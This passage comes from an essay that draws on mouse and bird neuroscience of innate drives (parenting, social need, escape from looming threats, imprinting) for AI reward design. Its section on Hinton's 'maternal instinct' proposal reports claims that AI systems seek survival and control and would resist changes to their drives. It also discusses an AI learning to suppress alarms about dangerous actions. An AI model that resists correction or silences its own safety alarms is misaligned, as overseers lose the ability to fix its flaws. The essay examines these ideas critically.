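Killing the galanin neurons impaired nearly every part of parenting. Virgin females of most laboratory strains look after pups without training, but those that lost more than half of these neurons stopped doing so, and many attacked pups. Only two of the 14 males that lost more than half cared for pups three weeks after mating, compared with nine of 12 controls.

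To test the opposite effect, Wu and colleagues used light to activate the neurons in six virgin males whenever a male's snout touched a pup. The males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without the light, but in only 2 of 18 with it. They also groomed the pups at length, but did not start retrieving them or building nests. In fathers, the light increased grooming but reduced crouching. Activating the whole population at once evidently produces only part of normal care.

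Virgin males attack pups largely because of what they smell. When Wu and colleagues tested virgin males without a working vomeronasal organ, few attacked the pups and many cared for them. A male that kills pups therefore already has the circuitry for looking after them.

### Separate outputs for approaching and grooming

Galanin neurons send fibers to about 20 brain regions. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) found that each region receives fibers from a mostly separate group of these neurons. They stimulated or silenced the fibers to three of the regions.

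| Destination of the fibers | Effect of activating them | Effect of silencing them in virgin females |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area that helps control movement | More grooming of pups, and fewer attacks by virgin males | Less grooming |
| Ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons | More climbing over a barrier to reach pups | Less climbing |
| Medial amygdala, which processes social smells | Less fighting between males, and less sniffing of male intruders by females | No clear effect |

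Activating the fibers to the ventral tegmental area made virgin males climb the barrier between them and the pups more often, but they still attacked the pups. So the motivation to reach a pup is separate from the tendency to treat it gently. The two normally occur together in parents, much as hunger normally brings a mouse to food before the circuit for chewing switches on.

The role of the fibers to the ventral tegmental area in everyday care is less certain. When Kohl and colleagues recorded the cells that send them, activity did not change significantly during parenting, though four of 12 mice showed a weak response on entering the nest. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, a later paper, identifies the galanin neurons that matter most as a core group that also carries the receptor for the hormone calcitonin.

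### Care and infanticide inhibit each other

*Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area* describes a group of hypothalamic neurons that promotes neglect of pups and aggression toward them, so the lack of a drive to care does not fully explain why mice attack pups. Silencing these neurons in virgin males reduced the number that attacked pups, and the effect lasted at least a day. But the males did not become more parental, and they fought adult intruders as much as before.

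Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, studied how females switch between killing pups and caring for them. Wild female mice often kill pups before becoming mothers, then care for pups devotedly while nursing. The switch involves two groups of neurons that express the estrogen receptor gene *Esr1*. The group in the MPOA, which includes most of the galanin neurons, promotes care. The group in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), part of the extended amygdala, promotes attack. Each group inhibits the other.

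Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which activating the BNST neurons with light caused females that had not been infanticidal to attack pups and suppressed maternal behavior in nursing mothers. Normal care returned when the light went off.

A simple model shows why mutual inhibition leads to a clear choice. Let $c$ be the activity of the care neurons and $a$ the activity of the attack neurons. Each group receives its own input, $I_c$ or $I_a$, and inhibits the other with strength $w$. Activity settles where

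$$c=\max(0,\;I_c-wa),\qquad a=\max(0,\;I_a-wc).$$

Suppose the attack input is 5 and the care input is 6. With weak inhibition ($w=0.5$), both groups stay active, at about 2.7 for attack and 4.7 for care. With strong inhibition ($w=2$), one group silences the other, and the outcome depends on the care input:

| Care input | Attack input | Outcome when $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Attack |
| 6 | 5 | Care or attack, depending on which group gets ahead first |
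| 12 | 5 | Care |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a gradual change in hormones could abruptly reverse an animal's behavior. In the middle range, two mice with the same inputs could treat a pup in opposite ways.

Reproductive state shifts the balance between the two groups, according to the review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026). Hunger can shift it too. Depriving virgin females of food, or activating their AgRP neurons, can make them neglect or attack pups, because AgRP neurons inhibit MPOA neurons by releasing GABA and NPY onto them. This happens only at certain stages of the reproductive cycle, depending on the ratio of estradiol to progesterone, according to *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities* (Neuroscience News).

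Becoming a father does not make an animal's parental care permanent. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes neurons near the hippocampus that send fibers to the medial preoptic area (MPOA), and activating these neurons increased infanticidal behavior in fathers.

### Pregnancy remodels the circuit in advance

A female mouse becomes a better parent before she gives birth. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (Ammari, Monaca et al., 2023) reports that virgins took an average of 478 seconds to retrieve a pup, while the same females took 40 seconds on day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before birth. Females that first met pups on day 18 were also highly parental, so practice wasn't necessary. Females without ovaries showed no comparable improvement.

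The hormone estradiol makes the galanin neurons quieter at rest but more excitable. Progesterone makes them grow more spines, the small protrusions where neurons receive many of their excitatory signals. Deleting the receptor for either hormone in these neurons alone prevented the improvement in care, and the mice were still impaired after giving birth.

Calcium imaging showed the combined effect late in pregnancy. Fewer galanin neurons were active overall, but their responses to pups were stronger and easier to distinguish from responses to other things. About a month after birth, hormone levels and the neurons' resting activity had returned to normal, but the extra excitatory connections, the selectivity for pups and most of the changes in behavior remained.

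Progesterone leaves the circuit with different connections, which goes further than turning a drive up or down. The change occurs without any experience of pups, so it is still compatible with an innate objective. Jamieson and Kohl nonetheless caution against treating parental circuits as fixed control systems. Their review also describes a preprint in which young mice abruptly began caring for pups between 14 and 15 days of age, regardless of earlier social experience. This happened while immune cells in the brain were pruning the connections onto galanin neurons. This evidence suggests that an animal's fixed objective can include scheduled changes.

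### Learning to retrieve pups

Experience can also produce parental care without the hormones of pregnancy. Jamieson and Kohl describe older experiments in which virgin female rodents began retrieving and licking pups after repeated contact with them, even when researchers had removed the females' ovaries or pituitary glands.

Virgins can also learn from mothers. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*, studied virgin females living with a mother and her litter. The mothers herded the virgins toward the nest and repeatedly retrieved pups in their presence. In a seminar abstract, Carcea reported that the more often a mother did either, the better the virgin later retrieved pups herself. That correlation alone doesn't show that the virgins learned by watching, but Jamieson and Kohl report that the learning depends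 partly on vision. Living with the mother also activated neurons in the virgin's paraventricular hypothalamus (PVH), where many of the brain's oxytocin neurons are.

Some of the learning takes place in the auditory cortex. A pup that strays from the nest makes ultrasonic calls, and females need the left auditory cortex, but not the right, to retrieve it efficiently. When neurons there respond to the calls, excitation and inhibition are closely matched in mothers but poorly matched in females with no experience of pups. Delivering oxytocin to the left auditory cortex helps females learn to retrieve pups faster. Pairing pup calls with oxytocin strengthens the cortex's responses by bringing inhibition into balance with excitation.

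Oxytocin therefore acts here as a teaching signal from the hypothalamus to the cortex. If the hypothalamus releases it in the right circumstances, such as close contact with pups and their mother, the cortex becomes more responsive to the sounds it receives at that time, whichever neurons represent them. This solves only part of the grounding problem, because a call that stands out must still make the female fetch the pup. Jamieson and Kohl note that one set of fibers from galanin neurons responds to live pups and their smell, but not to recorded calls or pup-like objects.

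Dopamine probably supplies another part. When a virgin female is learning to retrieve pups, her dopamine neurons respond most strongly when she touches one. The response shrinks as she becomes more efficient, like a prediction error. Silencing the neurons at the moment of contact makes her retrieve less well later. Pups can be powerful rewards. In experiments that Jamieson and Kohl cite, female rats pressed a lever more often for pups than for cocaine.

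Learned care also appears more stable. Hunger makes some inexperienced virgin females attack pups, but it does not have this effect on virgins that have become used to caring for them.

### Isolation and reunion

Mice seek out other adults as well as pups. Adult females prefer to live in groups. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which also did the early work on galanin neurons, has found that these females' need for company behaves much like hunger.

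In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sister mice that had shared a cage, kept each alone for up to five days, and then measured how much they interacted during a ten-minute reunion. They used females because isolated males tend to fight or mate when they meet another mouse. In all six strains tested, isolated mice spent more time in contact than mice that had stayed together. This rebound grew with the length of isolation, up to five days, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over that time. The effect was strong in the FVB strain, moderate in the common C57 strain and weak in two others, so genes influence how much isolation matters to a mouse.

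The isolated mice preferred a group of mice to a single mouse and showed less interest than usual in strangers. They weren't simply more anxious or more curious, since they did no worse on two anxiety tests and did not investigate objects more.

Imaging in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the preoptic area, revealed two groups of neurons. One was active while a mouse was alone, fell quiet quickly when a companion arrived, and became active again when it left. The other was silent during isolation and active during reunion. In FVB mice, more isolation neurons became active as isolation went on, up to a limit. In both FVB and C57 mice, stronger activity in these neurons went with a larger rebound in social interaction at reunion.

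Liu and colleagues then used light to control each set of neurons. Activating the isolation neurons made group-housed mice seek contact as if they had been alone. Activating these neurons before a reunion also increased contact afterward, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. This resembles the lasting hunger that AgRP neurons produce. Mice avoided a chamber where the researchers activated the isolation neurons, and silencing these neurons reduced the rebound in contact.

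Activating the reunion neurons reduced the rebound in isolated mice, and mice preferred the chamber where these neurons were activated. About 80% of the neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company can switch off the signal of need. But silencing the reunion neurons did not prolong the rebound. The silencing may have missed too many of the cells, or mice may have some other way of becoming satisfied.

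The isolation neurons, like the galanin neurons, have separate outputs. Activating their fibers to the lateral habenula, an area involved in aversion, made mice avoid a place but did not make them more sociable. Activating their fibers to the arcuate nucleus reduced eating. Isolated mice lost weight, so the need for company, which resembles hunger, can also compete with it. Oxytocin neurons in the PVH also became active during isolation, and silencing them made the rebound smaller.

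### Touch as evidence of company

A brain can measure glucose in the blood, but it has no equivalent measure of companionship. Liu and colleagues tested which senses a mouse uses instead. They separated sisters with a perforated divider that let them hear and smell each other but not touch. After three days, the rebound was about as large as after living completely alone. Blind mice had a normal rebound, and so did mice that could not detect pheromones with the vomeronasal organ.

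Touch affected how mice responded to isolation. A drug that dulls touch-sensitive neurons outside the brain made isolated mice take longer to satisfy their need for contact. Mice born without certain touch neurons had a smaller rebound after isolation, as if being alone had affected them less.

The researchers next gave mice a choice between a tunnel lined with soft cloth and a bare one. The test resembles Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys separated from their mothers clung to a soft cloth figure more than to a wire one. After a day alone, FVB mice ran through the cloth tunnel more often than the bare one, while mice that had been living in groups had no preference. Running through the cloth tunnel 30 times reduced the rebound at the next reunion, but running through the bare tunnel did not. Keeping a cloth tunnel in the cage during isolation also reduced the rebound.

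The cloth acted on the same neurons as a companion does. It inhibited more than 90% of the 15 identified isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the 27 reunion neurons. The sample is small, and C57 mice did not show the preference for cloth, perhaps because they rely less on touch or have a weaker need for company. Still, in FVB mice a piece of fabric can partly satisfy a social drive.

In the wild, touch is good evidence of company, since few things other than another mouse are soft and warm and brush along the body. The drive can therefore respond to touch without any learned concept of a companion. But touch itself doesn't provide the benefits of living in a group, such as protection from predators, so a mouse alone with a cloth tunnel gets none of them. If reward is a reduction in need, as in the homeostatic formula, then anything that reduces the signal of need is rewarding, whether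 or not it provides the benefits the drive evolved to secure.

Hunger also relies on early evidence, but signals from the gut later correct it. Nobody has identified a comparable delayed check on touch. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the cloth loses its effect over weeks, or whether a mouse would choose it over another mouse. The reunion neurons responded only partially to the cloth, which suggests that a real companion provides something the cloth does not.

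Parental circuits may be harder to satisfy with a substitute because they combine cues from several senses. Jamieson and Kohl report that removing one sense has little effect on maternal behavior, while removing two or more causes severe deficits. Using several cues lets a mother recognize pups in the dark or when they are silent. Whether it also protects her against imitations depends on how the brain combines the cues. A circuit that responds to any sufficiently strong cue is easier to fool than one that requires several at once.

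### Hinton's maternal instinct

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that companies should give AI systems "maternal instincts" (Fortune, 2025). Hinton expects intelligent agents to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, so he doubts that people can keep AI systems submissive once the systems are more intelligent than they are. In remarks quoted in Futurism's *Mommy Issues*, he said that AI will replace people if it doesn't parent them, and that the only existing model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

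Hinton also argues that most AI systems with such an instinct would not want to remove their concern for people, because they would not want people to die. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026 that current systems' "main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal people give them.

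Fortune remarked that the maternal metaphor draws on traditional ideals of femininity. The biology gives little reason to limit the idea to mothers, since fathers care for pups using the same galanin neurons. Other critics question whether AI could have an instinct. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) describes a dispute between Hinton and cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or a prediction tool. That dispute matters less for reward design, because a trained system can reliably protect or harm people whether or not it feels anything.

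A more practical objection is that a maternal AI that people can't dismiss would also be hard to correct. If developers got its instinct slightly wrong, the people in its care would have little power to fix it. Hinton argues that the AI would protect its maternal instinct from change, but it might protect a flawed version too. Experiments on mice can't settle whether it would, because mice can't edit their own drives.

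The circuit evidence supports part of Hinton's proposal. A small, genetically specified population of neurons can make an animal spend time and energy on a helpless one, and can stop a male from killing it. It is less clear how far this applies to people. Dayu Lin, a senior member of the team that studied infanticide in females, cautioned in an NYU Langone announcement that the two regions may not play the same roles in humans. People also feel compassion for others they know only by description, which a detector for an infant's smell or touch cannot explain.

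But the same evidence gives little support to the idea that maternal instinct is a single, dependable safeguard. Hormones, hunger, smells and experience all affect whether a mouse cares for a pup, and activating one group of neurons can suppress care even in a nursing mother. Care can also involve aggression toward others. Jamieson and Kohl describe how nursing mice attack unfamiliar adults to protect their litters. An AI with an equivalent drive would need some way to determine whom to protect and what it may do to everyone else.

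In the experiments with virgin males, stimulation made the mice work harder to reach pups but did not make them gentler. Similarly, rewarding an AI for seeking people out or attending to them would not necessarily teach it to treat them well. Wu and colleagues also found that mothers and fathers that had lost most of their galanin neurons neglected pups but did not attack them, whereas virgin females with similar losses often attacked them. In mice that have mated, something other than the drive to care prevents attacks. This favors training an AI not to harm people separately from training it to help them, so that it still avoids harming them if the training to help fails.

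## Escape from danger: innate detectors and learned override

A mouse can't safely learn by trial and error that hawks are dangerous, so it helps to have an alarm that works the first time a hawk appears. Genes can specify such an alarm only if it responds to simple cues, which falling leaves and cloud shadows also produce. Mice can learn to ignore some of these false alarms, so their escape behavior shows how a learner can override an innate reaction and what it risks by doing so.

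### A dark disk overhead

In *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, Yilmaz and Meister (2013) put mice in a box with a monitor for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. A black disk appeared above each mouse and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of its visual field in a quarter of a second. This happened 15 times, with half-second pauses. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three mice started running less than 250 milliseconds after the disk first appeared, before it had finished growing.

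Mice never fled within a second from a white disk that expanded, a white disk that shrank or a disk that darkened without growing. A black disk expanding beneath the floor did not make them flee either. They fled within a second when a black disk overhead expanded at 35 degrees per second, but not when it expanded at a tenth of that speed. The alarm therefore responds to dark edges spreading outward overhead at about the right speed, and it does not require a concept of a bird.

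Some of this selectivity begins in the eye. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a type of retinal neuron, the VG3 amacrine cell, that responds strongly to looming shapes but not to related kinds of motion. These cells excite two types of neuron that carry signals from the eye to the brain.

The response is innate but varies with an animal's living conditions. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory during the study and found that mice housed at Harvard always ran, while some of those housed at Caltech froze. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues, 2022) compared mice kept alone with mice kept in groups, both in the same kind of large pen. The solitary mice fled in 17 of 18 trials and the group-housed mice in 26 of 45.

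### A threshold for escape

The shortest path from the eye to escape runs from the retina directly to the superior colliculus, and from there directly to the periaqueductal gray (PAG), the midbrain area that starts the escape, according to the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*. Lenzi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Evans and colleagues in which activity in the colliculus increased with the strength of the threat. The mouse fled only after this input brought the PAG neurons to a threshold.

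Tiago Branco's laboratory, which did the 2018 work, has since recorded from inside PAG neurons while mice escaped. *Primed to fire* (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, 2026) reports that these neurons are silent while a mouse explores safely, but need thousands of times less input to fire than cells elsewhere in the brain. Some fired at a threat even when the mouse did not run. Whether it ran depended on how many cells fired, and the escape command was the same for threatening sights and sounds.

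Evolution can adjust this threshold. A deer mouse species that lives in open fields needs about twice the stimulus intensity to flee as a closely related species, according to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Decides to Flee or Freeze*. The researchers traced the difference to the dorsal PAG. Running may be less useful in an open field, which has little cover and where movement attracts attention. Branco's group suspects that hunger and experience can also move the threshold, but has not yet shown how.

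The full circuit has more branches than this. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found separate groups of neurons in the colliculus for running and freezing. *A shared speed encoding model for running and backing away behaviours* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the cortex can also make a mouse run, through its own set of PAG neurons.

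### Where to run

The alarm can trigger escape, but the mouse has to learn where safety is. In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, Vale, Evans and Branco (2017) put mice on a round platform with 20 identical holes, only one of which led to a shelter. After the mice had explored for seven minutes, a dark disk expanded either directly above them or between them and the shelter. They ran to the shelter in both cases, even when they had to run toward the disk.

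The mice relied on memory to find the shelter. When the researchers removed a shelter from the center of the platform and played a frightening sound, the mice ran to the empty spot and stopped. They learned a shelter's location in one visit, sometimes as short as 18 seconds. What they knew about their surroundings also affected whether they ran. The sound made mice flee every time when they were outside the shelter but only 6% of the time when they were inside it. If the researchers closed the shelter, mice usually froze under the disk.

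To choose an escape route, an animal needs a preference among routes as well as a map of its surroundings. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) gave mice two routes to a shelter. Mice took the right-hand route 49% of the time when the two were equally long, and 83% of the time when the left-hand route was about twice as long. They already preferred the shorter route at their first threat, after about 11 minutes of exploring, so they had not learned this preference from earlier escapes. Claudi and colleagues conclude that mice innately prefer short routes that point toward the shelter, and only have to learn the layout.

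Claudi and colleagues then trained reinforcement learning programs in a simulated maze on the paths that real mice had taken while exploring. Q-learning, which is related to temporal-difference learning but has no world model, failed to learn the way to the shelter. Two programs that used a world model learned it from more than half of the paths, and chose the shorter route over 94% of the time. This suggests that mice also use a world model, though a simpler learner with some built-in knowledge of distance might do as well.

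The programs received a reward for reaching the shelter, even though nothing threatened them during exploration. If mice also find shelter rewarding when they are safe, they have a reason to learn the way there before they need it.

The hypothalamus helps combine the alarm with this spatial knowledge. The dorsal premammillary nucleus, at the back of the hypothalamus, connects to both the PAG and areas of the thalamus involved in navigation. Mice need both connections to adapt their escape from a moderate threat to their surroundings, but only the PAG connection for the stereotyped panic that a feeling of suffocation causes. Another group of defense neurons, in the anterior hypothalamus, receives signals from the hippocampus, which stores spatial memories. *Hippocampal-hypothalamic circuit controls context-dependent innate defensive responses* reports that silencing this pathway impaired mice's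 escape to a shelter they had already found.

### Learning to ignore the disk

Lenzi and colleagues taught mice that the disk was harmless by blocking access to the shelter and presenting 24 looming stimuli over 16 minutes, beginning with faint ones. They then removed the barrier and tested the mice with a high-contrast disk. The trained mice fled in 6 of 177 trials, compared with 125 of 132 for untrained mice. The effect lasted at least two weeks, although only four mice were tested at that point. The trained mice still fled from a burst of noise in 11 of 12 trials, so training had not made them fearless in general.

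Recent escapes interfered with this learning. Mice that ran from the disk three times in the 12 minutes before training still fled in 13 of 18 trials after training, whereas mice without this earlier test fled in only 1 of 30. The first group had seen more harmless disks, so fewer exposures cannot explain why they kept fleeing. Lenzi and colleagues suggest that fleeing temporarily makes the escape circuit more excitable.

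Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, used a similar procedure to find where the brain learns to ignore the disk. They used light to silence higher visual areas, the parts of the visual cortex that process signals from the primary visual cortex. This did not affect escape in untrained mice. When they silenced these areas in seven mice during training, the mice kept fleeing afterward. Silencing them in eight mice that had already learned to ignore the disk made no significant difference. These areas were therefore necessary for learning to ignore the disk, but not for continuing to ignore it.

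The lasting change was in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a mostly inhibitory area next to the thalamus. It receives signals from the eye and the higher visual areas, and it can suppress activity in the colliculus. Before training, other neurons inhibit the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas. During training, the brain releases endocannabinoids, its own cannabis-like chemicals, which weaken this inhibition. The vLGN cells then respond more strongly to the disk and suppress the escape circuit. Mice did not learn to ignore the disk when the researchers blocked endocannabinoid production in the vLGN.

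To test whether training had erased the escape response, Mederos and colleagues used light to silence the vLGN in nine trained mice. The mice immediately started fleeing again, and they went back to ignoring the disk when the researchers turned off the light. A simple model shows why this result favors inhibition over erasure. In the model, a mouse flees when the signal from the disk minus the inhibition is at least 5.

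| Condition | Signal from the disk | Inhibition | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 1 | 9 | Flees |
| After training, if the response is inhibited | 10 | 7 | 3 | Stays |
| The same mouse with the vLGN silenced | 10 | 0 | 10 | Flees |
| After training, if the response is erased | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stays |
| The same mouse with the vLGN silenced | 2 | 0 | 2 | Stays |

The experiment matches the inhibited case, so the innate response was still available. It does not rule out some weakening elsewhere, because a signal of 6 would also make the mouse flee once the inhibition was gone. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, had already found that suppressing the vLGN lowers the threshold for escape in general. More specific evidence comes from the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual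 areas. Activating them stopped untrained mice from fleeing, and destroying them before training impaired learning.

### Fear that returns by another route

In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) showed mice repeated sets of 15 looming disks over six days, with no shelter. The mice stopped freezing and sheltering in response to the disk. They responded just as little in a different arena in another room, and their responses were still reduced three weeks later. After similar training, learned fears often return in a new place or after a delay. A mouse that has learned to ignore the disk can also learn to fear it again.

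The researchers then gave the mice one session in which a foot shock came at the end of a set of disks. The next day, the mice froze when they saw the disk, but their use of the shelter did not increase significantly. A shock without the disk did not bring the fear back. Mice did not learn to fear a disk that only darkened when it was paired with the shock, even after the same number of earlier exposures. Some trace of the innate fear apparently remained and made the fear easier to relearn.

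After the six days of training, the colliculus and PAG responded much less to the disk, as they would if the vLGN inhibited them more strongly. But their calcium responses did not recover significantly when the fear returned, so the renewed freezing seems to depend on a different circuit.

Conway and colleagues found part of that circuit in the ventral hippocampus. They labeled the cells there that were active when eight mice first saw the disk, then silenced those cells at each later stage. Silencing them did not affect the original fear or bring it back after the mice had learned to ignore the disk. After the shock, the mice froze only when the cells were not silenced. The paper's full title says that both extinction and relearning rely on the hippocampus, but the silencing experiments show only that these cells are necessary for the relearned fear.

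Experience can also make a mouse more cautious. *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity* found that after a foot shock they could not escape, mice fled from a threat while it was still farther away. Recordings in the colliculus showed a lasting change consistent with fleeing at a greater distance.

### Innate reactions to smells

Smells can also trigger innate attraction or avoidance. The posterolateral cortical amygdala, one area that controls these reactions, is in a part of the brain that Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. Signals from each type of odor receptor reach a consistent location there, unlike in the main olfactory cortex. This gives genes a way to connect particular smells to particular reactions.

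*Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* (Howe, Chan et al., 2026) found that activating neurons at the front of the cortical amygdala made mice avoid a place, while activating neurons at the back attracted them. The front neurons connect mainly to the medial amygdala and the back neurons mainly to the nucleus accumbens. Silencing these neurons only partly removed the innate reactions to odors, so other circuits probably contribute.

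The researchers also imaged 345 neurons in 13 mice while presenting two attractive, two neutral and two aversive odors. They gave each neuron a score,

$$V=\frac{\text{response to attractive odors}-\text{response to aversive odors}}{\text{total response}}.$$

The scores did not differ significantly between the front and the back. The combined activity of many neurons identified the odor, but the activity patterns for two aversive odors were no more similar than those for an aversive and an attractive one. The neurons therefore seem to represent which odor is present, and their connections seem to determine whether the mouse approaches or avoids it.

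If an aversive odor activates the front and back about equally, something other than the balance between them must make the mouse avoid it. The mice were head-fixed during imaging and showed no reliable attraction or avoidance, so the recordings may have missed the activity that causes avoidance.

Even so, the stimulation results are good evidence that innate valuation also occurs outside the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes could keep the rest of the theory by drawing the border between the subsystems through the amygdala, with this part in the steering subsystem.

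### How easily should experience silence an alarm?

A mouse that flees from every harmless shadow loses time for feeding, but one that ignores a hawk may die. Suppose a needless escape costs 1 unit and failing to flee from a hawk costs 1,000. If $p$ is the probability that the disk is a hawk, fleeing is worthwhile when

$$1000p>1,$$

or when $p$ is above 0.1%. A learner that starts with no idea how often disks are dangerous, treating every rate as equally likely, should put the risk at 1 in 26 after seeing 24 harmless ones. That is about 4%, still far too high to ignore. With these costs, it would need to see about 1,000 harmless disks.

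Real mice stop fleeing much sooner. They may have better evidence than this calculation includes, since hawks don't usually appear every 40 seconds and then vanish. Ignoring a disk on one ceiling would be sensible, but Conway and colleagues' mice also ignored it in an unfamiliar arena, where what they had learned about the old ceiling might not apply.

Later experience can correct the mistake only if the mouse survives it, and a mouse that ignores a real hawk may not. In the laboratory, a shock restored some fear, but the mice froze and did not resume fleeing to shelter.

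The same problem would arise for an AI system that could learn to suppress an internal alarm about dangerous actions. False alarms would give it many chances to learn suppression, while real dangers might be too rare to correct what it learned. Designers could limit how far learning can suppress the alarm. In the simple model above, if inhibition could never exceed 4, a disk with a signal of 10 would always trigger escape, but the mouse could still learn to ignore a faint disk with a signal of 6. However, strong but harmless signals would continue to cause false alarms.

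It would also help to store the learned suppression separately from the detector, as mice appear to do in the vLGN. Developers who found that a system had learned to ignore a real danger could then remove the suppression without rebuilding the detector.

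## Imprinting and birdsong: innate drives with learned targets

Genes can specify an alarm for dark, expanding shapes because hawks look much the same to every generation of mice. But a newly hatched chick needs to stay close to its mother, and genes cannot describe one particular hen. Chicks, ducklings and goslings instead learn whom to follow in their first days of life, a process called filial imprinting. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) describes the most famous case. Konrad Lorenz found that goslings from an incubator attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching, and when that was Lorenz's boots, they followed him.

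### What a chick prefers at first sight

To find out what chicks prefer before they learn anything, researchers hatch them in darkness and test them the first time they see. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed animations made only of moving points of light to chicks hatched this way. The chicks approached points that moved like a walking animal, whether the animal was a hen or a cat.

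Shape also affects which objects chicks prefer. They prefer a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, to a box covered with scrambled pieces of one, according to *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews experiments that traced this preference to the head and neck, and then to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The preference is not specific to chickens, since chicks also approach a stuffed duck or polecat. McCabe suggests that such a loose preference could still be useful where hens are more common than predators.

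Not every plausible cue turns out to be innate. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports exactly what its title says.

### Learning one object

These preferences influence what a chick imprints on but don't determine it. Chicks will imprint on plastic cylinders and computer displays, and 15 minutes of exposure can be enough, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*. They attach more strongly to objects they approach spontaneously.

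A chick has to recognize its mother from every side, and two features of imprinting may help. In one experiment that McCabe describes, chicks saw a red or yellow object and could then press a pedal to see either color. After 15 minutes of exposure they chose the new color, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. A brief preference for slight novelty could lead a chick to look at its mother from new angles. Chicks also seem to group things they see in quick succession. They later had more trouble learning which of two objects signaled food if the objects had alternated every few seconds rather than every half hour.

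The innate preference and the learned attachment depend on partly different circuits. Destroying a forebrain region called the IMM eliminated learned preferences for a colored box or cylinder, but only reduced the preference for a stuffed jungle fowl.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how the two could fit together. A crude detector in the bird's midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like. During the sensitive period, the hours or days when imprinting normally happens, each response trains a short-term predictor to recognize whatever the bird is seeing. When this period ends, the training signal stops permanently. As in the salt example, the predictor has a genetically specified connection to the steering subsystem, which rewards the bird for staying near the object.

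Byrnes calls this plausible but says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply, and the permanent stop doesn't fit the evidence. Chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball came to prefer the other color after long exposure to it, and chicks can later imprint on a third object. McCabe argues that imprinting largely ends its own sensitive period, because an attached chick avoids unfamiliar things and rarely learns about them. The first attachment also leaves a lasting trace. After three days alone, chicks that had switched to a second object began to prefer the first again.

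### Teaching a program to find hands

A crude detector can also provide the training signal for learning a whole category. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learned to find human hands in video without labeled examples. Infants learn about hands early, even though hands change shape constantly and rarely stand out in a scene.

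The program has one built-in cue, called a "mover" event, in which something moves up to a stationary thing and changes it. The program divides the image into small squares and looks for one that stays still for two seconds, has motion enter and leave within a second, and then stays still again but looks different. A hand taking a cup from a table produces this sequence, but a ball rolling past does not, because the table looks the same afterward.

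About 65% of the image regions that the program selected this way contained hands. Selecting regions by motion alone gave 17%, and three more general methods gave less than 2%. The program then trained a detector on the selected regions. At first, 97% of what the detector identified as hands were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly ones grasping something. To find more, the program followed each hand for up to two seconds as it changed shape, and learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a detector trained on hand-labeled images. The videos lasted about 65 minutes in total.

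The program then used mover events to learn to judge where people were looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the program paired an image of the face at that moment with the direction from the face to the object. For a new face, it found the ten most similar faces in memory and averaged their directions, weighting closer matches more heavily. Its accuracy on new people approached that of two human observers.

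The program also had a built-in face detector and could track moving things, so it did not rely on the mover cue alone. The results do not show that infants learn this way, and the comparisons with other methods reflect the state of computer vision in 2012. But they do show that a learner can start with a rule simple enough for genes to specify and reach a concept that genes could not describe. The cue can also lead the learner to the wrong thing. Ullman and colleagues predict that infants who often watched a mechanical device move objects would come to treat the device somewhat like a hand.

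### A song stored as a standard

Young male zebra finches learn a standard for their own behavior. They memorize the song of an adult tutor, usually by about 35 days of age, and then practice until their own song settles at around 90 days. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, give this timetable. If $s$ is what the bird sings and $s^*$ is the song it has stored, a simple version of the reward is

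$$r=-\text{distance}(s,\,s^*).$$

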